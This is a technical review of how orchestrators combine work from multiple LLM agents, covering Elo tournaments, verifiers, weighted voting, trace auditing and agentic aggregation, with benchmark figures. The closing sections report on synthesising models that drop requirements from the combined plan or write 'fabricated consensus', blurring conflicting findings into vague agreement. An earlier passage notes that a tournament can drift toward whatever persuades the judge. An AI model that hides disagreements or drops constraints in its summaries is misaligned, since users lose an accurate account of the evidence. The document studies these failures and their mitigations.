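Research ideas can't be checked against known answers, so their ranking depends on the judge. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system of Gemini agents that propose hypotheses and rank them in an Elo tournament. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. The agent running the tournament favors matches between similar hypotheses and prioritizes new and high-ranking ones. Top-ranked hypotheses are compared in a simulated debate of several turns, and lower-ranked ones in a single quick comparison. Using the debate prompt made rankings of strong hypotheses more accurate than a plain comparison did, and reduced the effect of presentation order. Other agents rewrite and combine the winners, and the new versions enter the tournament.

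Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. But the system's own judge assigns the ratings, and later hypotheses build on earlier winners, so some of the rise may come from learning what the judge rates highly. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that such tournaments can settle on ideas that persuade the judge but aren't true.

Outside checks are more encouraging but small. On 11 research goals, the experts who had set them ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three Gemini and OpenAI models, without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 (1 is best, 4 is worst), but this is only slightly better than the four systems' overall average of 2.5. Cancer specialists also picked five existing drugs from Co-Scientist's thirty top-ranked proposals for treating leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia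 cells in the laboratory. One of three less conventional proposals also inhibited them. Nobody tested low-ranked proposals, so the experiments can't show that higher-ranked drugs are more likely to work.

There is some evidence that a tournament can make answers worse when the judge is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues ran their cycle of comparing and rewriting answers on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The accuracy of the top-ranked answer fell from 58.5% to 54.3% over two generations, while the accuracy of a majority vote over the same pools rose by 3.1 points. Accuracy improved in mathematics, biology and physics but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences, which had only eight questions.

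### Coding agents, and candidates that can be tested

The 2026 tournaments over coding agents compare whole attempts at a task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) judges each attempt on three criteria, repeats each evaluation eight times and turns the verdicts into scores, with no extra training. On one of its benchmarks, a single attempt succeeded 76.1% of the time, and the attempt the judge selected succeeded 78.2% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded 84.4% of the time, so the judge achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

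*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses the same tournament for NVIDIA's open models. For a command-line task, it arranges five attempts in a random ring and compares each with its neighbours. It then picks one or two of them as pivots and compares the remaining attempts with those. On its software-repair benchmarks there are only three attempts, so the ring already covers every pair. The tournament therefore saves calls only when the pool is larger.

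When the candidates are programs, the orchestrator can run tests instead of asking for judgments. With complete tests, it finds a correct candidate whenever there is one. In the knockout example, eight test runs would find the correct candidate every time, while seven judgments would find it 51% of the time. On all 192 of Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, a random candidate was right 61% of the time, and the top candidate in the pairwise ranking of the initial pool was right 72% of the time. Testing all twenty candidates against the official verdict would have raised this to 83%.

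When the score is reliable, the orchestrator can rank attempts by score instead of by judgment, and the remaining question is how to produce good attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 12 long tasks, including writing formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips, where a program could score every attempt. With a 27-billion-parameter model and a budget of 100 agents, ten teams of ten, collaborating only within each team, beat 100 isolated agents on ten of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks that included that comparison.

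Most real tests are incomplete, so every extra candidate is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Chen and colleagues note that if the checker is imperfect, choosing the best-scoring attempt can become less accurate as the pool grows. Suppose that in the same pool of eight, the one correct program passes the tests and each wrong one has a 20% chance of passing. Choosing at random among the programs that pass succeeds 52% of the time, about the same as the knockout alone. Holding a knockout among them succeeds about 79% of the time. This assumes that the judge is as accurate on these programs as on the rest. It is probably somewhat less accurate, because a wrong program that passes the tests is likely to look right as well.

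Sometimes the orchestrator can use the real test only a few times. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system that works under this limit in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The system groups similar programs into clusters, ranks the clusters in a tournament, and then uses its limited checks according to a fixed plan. Model judgment works well here because a ranking error wastes one check, and the real test still determines which program counts.

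## How much of each agent's work should the orchestrator read?

When the agents finish, the orchestrator has each agent's answer and the full trace of the work that produced it. For a research question, the answer may be a single name, while the trace holds dozens of searches and the pages they returned.

| What the orchestrator reads | What it loses | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | All reasoning and evidence | None for a vote, one short call for a synthesis |
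| Structured records | The reasoning | One short call |
| Summaries | Whatever each summary leaves out | One long call per agent, plus one to combine them |
| Full traces | Nothing, if they fit in the context window | One call that grows with every agent |
| Only the steps where agents disagree | Errors that all agents share | One short call per disagreement |
| Traces searched on demand | Whatever the search misses | Several calls within one context window |

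Small models gained little or nothing from reading full traces on short reasoning questions, but an orchestrator that searched the traces did best on long research tasks.

### Short records instead of reasoning

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DarkForest*, have three agents answer alone. A program turns each response into a record that holds the answer in a standard form, the agent's stated confidence, and whether the answer was readable. It then groups matching answers and scores each answer $z$:

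$$s(z) = R_z \sum_{i \in S_z} \alpha_i\,\rho_i\,\delta_i\,(0.5 + c_i).$$

$S_z$ is the set of agents that gave the answer, and $c_i$ is agent $i$'s confidence from 0 to 1. The other values come from practice questions with known answers. $\alpha_i$ is how often agent $i$ was right, and $R_z$ is how often this exact group of agents was right when its members agreed. $\rho_i$ lowers the weight of badly formatted answers, and $\delta_i$ lowers the weight of agents that tend to make the same mistakes.

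Suppose agents 1 and 2 answer Venus to the planet question and agent 3 answers Mercury, all with confidence 0.9. Agents 1 and 2 are each right half the time on practice questions, and agent 3 is right 70% of the time. When the first two agreed against agent 3, they were right 35% of the time and agent 3 was right 65% of the time. The scores are

$$0.35 \times (0.5 + 0.5) \times 1.4 = 0.49 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.65 \times 0.7 \times 1.4 = 0.64,$$

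so Mercury wins with 57% of the total, although a majority vote would return Venus. The practice questions put Mercury's chance at 65%, so the score is only a rough guide to the probability.

A coordinator model then gets the question and a summary of these scores and writes the final answer. If the coordinator contradicts an answer with strong support and a clear lead, a fixed rule restores that answer.

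With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, DarkForest beat a majority vote over the same three answers on competition math (76.8% against 71.8%), MMLU-Pro (58.4% against 53.0%) and legal questions (68.0% against 65.0%). On GPQA it scored half a point lower than the vote. On MMLU-Pro it used 5,900 tokens per question, compared with 5,100 for the vote and 24,600 for a system that passes messages between agents.

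On math, DarkForest's whole gain came from weighting agents by their past accuracy, which scored 76.8% against 71.2% for equal weights. Removing the coordinator made no difference. The team included a model specialised in math, and the main comparison leaves out the best agent working alone, which might have done as well. DarkForest needed 50 to 114 practice questions for each benchmark, so it suits a system that handles many questions of the same kind.

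### The trouble with full traces

Li and colleagues also varied how much the coordinator reads, using GPQA questions.

| What the coordinator reads | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and answers | 40.0% | 3,436 |
| The same, plus short summaries of the reasoning | 40.0% | 4,136 |
| Full responses | 36.7% | 5,005 |

They conclude that long traces can distract the coordinator. The evidence is weak because the test apparently used fewer than the full 198 questions, since no number of right answers out of 198 gives 40.0%. The scores fit a set of 30 questions or a multiple of 30, so the gap amounts to one to six questions. The reduction in tokens is more certain.

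There is stronger evidence that passing unsorted text through many models does harm. *ReM-MoA* (Ping, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a Mixture-of-Agents with up to nine layers, each with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the standard version, which passes on every answer in full, accuracy on competition math rose from 65.0% with one layer to 70.0% with three, then fell to 61.0% with nine. On a revised version of MMLU, accuracy fell with every added layer, from 61.5% to 52.4%.

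Their version adds a reviewer model that reads a layer's traces together and gives each one a score and a reason. Later agents then read different selections of the traces, such as the two best, the two worst, or one of each. With nine layers, this reached 81.0% on math and 68.9% on the revised MMLU. With a single layer, it scored 2.0 to 3.6 points higher than the standard version on all five benchmarks. In that setting, the two versions differ mainly in whether the final model gets scores and reasons along with the traces. The reviewer takes an extra model call per layer.

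### Reading only where the agents disagree

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, by Yang, Li and colleagues, presents a system called AgentAuditor that skips the steps on which agents agree. It works as follows:

1. A program splits each trace into single steps and turns each step into numbers that represent its meaning.
2. It inserts the traces one by one into a tree. A step that closely matches an existing one joins it, and any other step starts a new branch.
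3. Wherever the tree splits, an auditor model reads the shared steps before the split and the next few steps of each branch. It checks facts, arithmetic, logic and assumptions, and picks a branch.
4. The auditor follows that branch to the next split and repeats this until it reaches an answer.

On the planet question, all five agents might begin by comparing the planets' orbits. Some might then use each planet's closest approach to Earth and others its average distance. The auditor would read only the step where they differ, and the question's wording ("averaged over time") calls for the average distance. An optional setting keeps several branches in case the auditor makes an early mistake. If those branches end in different answers, the auditor compares them or solves the problem itself.

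Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on questions with known answers. They varied how many agents supported the right branch so that the auditor couldn't learn to pick the most popular branch. The table compares the auditor with a judge that reads whole traces and with a model that solves the question again. AMC is a set of competition math problems.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Auditor | Judge | New solution |
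|---|---|---|---|
| School math, majority was right | 97.3% | 89.6% | 76.9% |
| School math, only a minority was right | 65.4% | 6.7% | 34.7% |
| AMC, majority was right | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| AMC, only a minority was right | 81.8% | 72.7% | 3.6% |

On school math, the auditor gets 2.7% of questions wrong when the majority is right, and 65.4% right when only a minority is right. It therefore beats a majority vote if there is at least one question where only a minority is right for every 24 where the majority is right. The judge would need about 37 for every 24, so it does worse than a vote in almost any realistic mix of questions.

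Averaged over four benchmarks and four ways of organising the agents, the auditor scored about 3.2 points higher than a majority vote. It used 973 tokens per question, against 1,762 for the judge. The gain depends heavily on how good the agents are. On school math, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B. The auditor had special training and the judge apparently had none, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage comes from reading less. The agents had also exchanged messages before the audit, which probably made their errors more alike than if they had worked alone.

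Merging traces step by step doesn't by itself protect a minority answer. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) scores each step by how many traces contain it, which mostly favors the majority answer because few traces contain the minority's steps. The method changes the answer only when the vote is close and one side's traces overlap more with each other. The correct traces overlapped 8.4 points more than those behind the leading wrong answer when the method corrected the vote, and 6.4 points less when it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Counting shared steps has the same weakness as counting answers, because copies of one model also repeat each other's faulty steps.

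### Searching the traces on demand

Agents that run dozens of searches produce more text than most orchestrators can fit in their context windows. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues ran eight agents on each question. The eight traces together averaged 97,000 to 576,000 tokens, depending on the model and task, and the context window was 128,000 tokens.

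Their system, AggAgent, treats the finished traces as something to search. The aggregator starts with the question and a list of each trace's length and tool use. It has four tools:

- One returns the agents' final answers.
- One searches a trace for keywords and returns the steps that match best.
- One returns a range of steps in full.
- One submits the final answer with a reason.

The aggregator usually reads all eight answers first to see where they differ. It then searches the traces for the evidence behind the disputed claims and opens a longer passage only when the search results aren't enough. It can't run new web searches, so it adds no outside tool costs or delays.

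Lee and colleagues tested GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters), Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5 (229 billion), using the same model as both agent and aggregator. BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and a subset of Humanity's Last Exam require one short answer. DeepSearchQA requires a complete list. HealthBench-Hard and ResearchRubrics require long texts, which a model scores against a list of criteria. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks.

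| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 30.01 | 40.15 | 44.02 |
| Majority vote | 32.84 | 43.42 | 47.83 |
| Most confident answer (best-of-N) | 38.99 | 49.82 | 52.75 |
| Synthesis from final answers | 42.58 | 52.78 | 54.90 |
| Synthesis from summaries | 41.21 | 51.69 | 53.88 |
| AggAgent | 47.90 | 55.83 | 57.31 |

The averages understate the benefit of voting because Lee and colleagues used the single agent's score on the three benchmarks where a vote is impossible. On the three with short answers, voting raised GLM's average from 33.8 to 39.5. AggAgent still reached 54.9, because agents that search the web often find the right answer in only one or two of eight attempts, so it can be outvoted.

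Most of the gain over a single agent comes from synthesizing the final answers alone. For GLM, this adds 12.6 points, and reading the traces adds another 5.3. About two thirds of that further gain comes from the two benchmarks with long texts. On BrowseComp-Plus, AggAgent and synthesis from answers differ by one question out of 150.

Summaries helped on search tasks, where they can keep the one fact that answers the question. They hurt on long-form writing because they lose detail that a good report needs. On BrowseComp, GLM scored 55.3 with summaries and 53.3 with final answers. On HealthBench-Hard, it scored 7.4 with summaries, compared with 8.7 for the single agent and 28.0 for AggAgent.

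#### What the aggregation costs

With eight agents, AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of running them, which is less than half the cost of one agent. Synthesis from final answers added 3.7%. Summarizing the traces added 41%, more than the cost of three extra agents, because a model has to read every trace in full. AggAgent's cost is capped at that of one context window, however many agents there are.

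Picking the most confident answer needs no further model calls, and with the strongest model it did nearly as well as AggAgent on search tasks. With MiniMax, AggAgent got only one to three more questions right on each of the four benchmarks that don't ask for long texts. On the long texts, stated confidence was unrelated to quality, and MiniMax's most confident answers were slightly worse than a single agent's.

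#### Which parts of the trace matter

Agents' private reasoning mattered less than what their tools returned. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the traces, AggAgent's average score fell by 2.8 points for GLM, 1.3 for Qwen and 0.03 for MiniMax. This finding is useful to builders because some commercial models hide their reasoning.

The order of reading matters too. A simpler system searched the traces once, filled the context window with the best matches and wrote an answer. AggAgent beat the best version of this system by 1.0 to 3.8 points, probably because AggAgent can look up a second claim after checking the first.

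Lee and colleagues then examined cases in which at least one MiniMax agent had the right answer but AggAgent still got the question wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam and DeepSearchQA, its search missed the decisive passage in only about a tenth of these cases. In most of the others, AggAgent found the evidence but misread or ignored it. A stronger model might have fixed these errors, but more reading would not have. MiniMax generally combined the traces of GLM agents better than GLM did, and on BrowseComp-Plus it even exceeded the oracle accuracy of the eight agents. A team with a limited budget could therefore run cheap agents and use an expensive model once, at the end, to combine their work.

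### When every agent is wrong

A synthesis can return an answer that no agent gave, which a vote or a selection can't. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, report that an aggregator reading complete traces recovers correct solutions even when all the agents agree on a wrong answer. They attribute this to complementary steps, in which one trace has the first half right and another the second. Their system rewords the question for each run of a single model so that the traces differ. It always writes a synthesis, even when the agents agree, and has an extra safeguard to protect the majority answer. They report that one model used this way outperforms a mixed pool of models in science, math and programming.

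Fadnavis and colleagues report that helpful corrections consistently outweigh harmful ones, but their abstract gives no rate for either. Whether to read the traces when the agents agree depends on those rates. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same label, they were right 91% of the time. To break even on such cases, an aggregator would have to correct wrong answers at ten times the rate it spoiled right ones. If it spoiled 2.7% of the right answers, as AgentAuditor did with right majorities on school math, it would have to correct about 28% of the wrong ones. Llama's unanimous answers on MuSiQue were right only about half the time, so the two rates would only need to be about equal there.

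When no candidate is correct, measured rates are much lower than 28%. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) compares three traces, finds where they disagree and may write a new solution. The table shows how many wrong votes it corrected.

| Wrong votes corrected | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three answers was right | 60 of 442 (14%) | 34 of 651 (5%) |
| None of the three was right | 3 of 864 (0.3%) | 4 of 885 (0.5%) |

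Overall, the method corrected more votes than it spoiled, but nearly all its corrections recovered an answer that one agent had already given. In most of the wrong votes, no agent had given the correct answer, and the method almost never fixed these. This may be because it focuses on disagreements, and the agents may have made the same mistake at the same step.

The aggregator may also get some of the new right answers by solving the problem itself. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, this worked better without the wrong solutions in its context. To show that traces help with unanimous errors, an experiment has to compare the synthesis with a fresh attempt by the same model.

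Requiring more agreement before overruling a majority vote doesn't reliably help. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) overrules the majority only if enough additional answers agree on something else, with the threshold set between five and eight. With helpers more accurate than the original agents, 84% of the changes were corrections when seven had to agree, and 54% when all eight did. The second figure comes from only five different questions, too few to show that requiring unanimity makes things worse. Stricter rules also led to fewer changes, and so fewer corrections.

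### Why synthesis wins here and loses elsewhere

In the 42-task experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues, picking a candidate beat writing a new answer on every task. AggAgent's results favour writing a new answer, partly because the aggregators had different things to read. The synthesising model in the 42-task experiment read three finished answers to open questions, and if two of them disagreed, it could rely only on its own judgment. AggAgent can look up the web page that an agent read and check whether it supports the claim. The traces of agents that only reason contain less to check, since most of the text comes from the same model that made the mistake. An aggregator can still check arithmetic and logic line by line, which is where AgentAuditor gained most.

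The measures differ too. Lee and colleagues score correctness and coverage, so a synthesis scores higher whenever it adds a missing fact, while the judges in the 42-task experiment chose the output they preferred overall. AggAgent was also at least as strong as the agents whose work it combined, unlike the writer in that experiment.

But an orchestrator can read a fact and still leave it out of the final text. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracks whether requirements survive when one agent combines the work of others. In one case, one of three agents reported that a company must keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. GPT-4.1 mini combined the three outputs into a detailed plan for the data system that left out both rules. In another case, an agent labelled a restriction on software sources as a critical security constraint, and the combined plan omitted it. A vote would have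 lost these requirements too, because only one agent mentioned each.

To make a synthesis coherent, a model may also hide a disagreement by replacing two conflicting findings with a vague sentence that fits both, which *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) calls fabricated consensus. The paper proposes that the system publish the synthesis only if it can trace the claims to their sources, and otherwise return a report of the conflicting positions and missing evidence. A simpler version uses one more model call to list every requirement and number in the agents' answers and check whether the final text keeps it, rejects it with a reason, or leaves it out.
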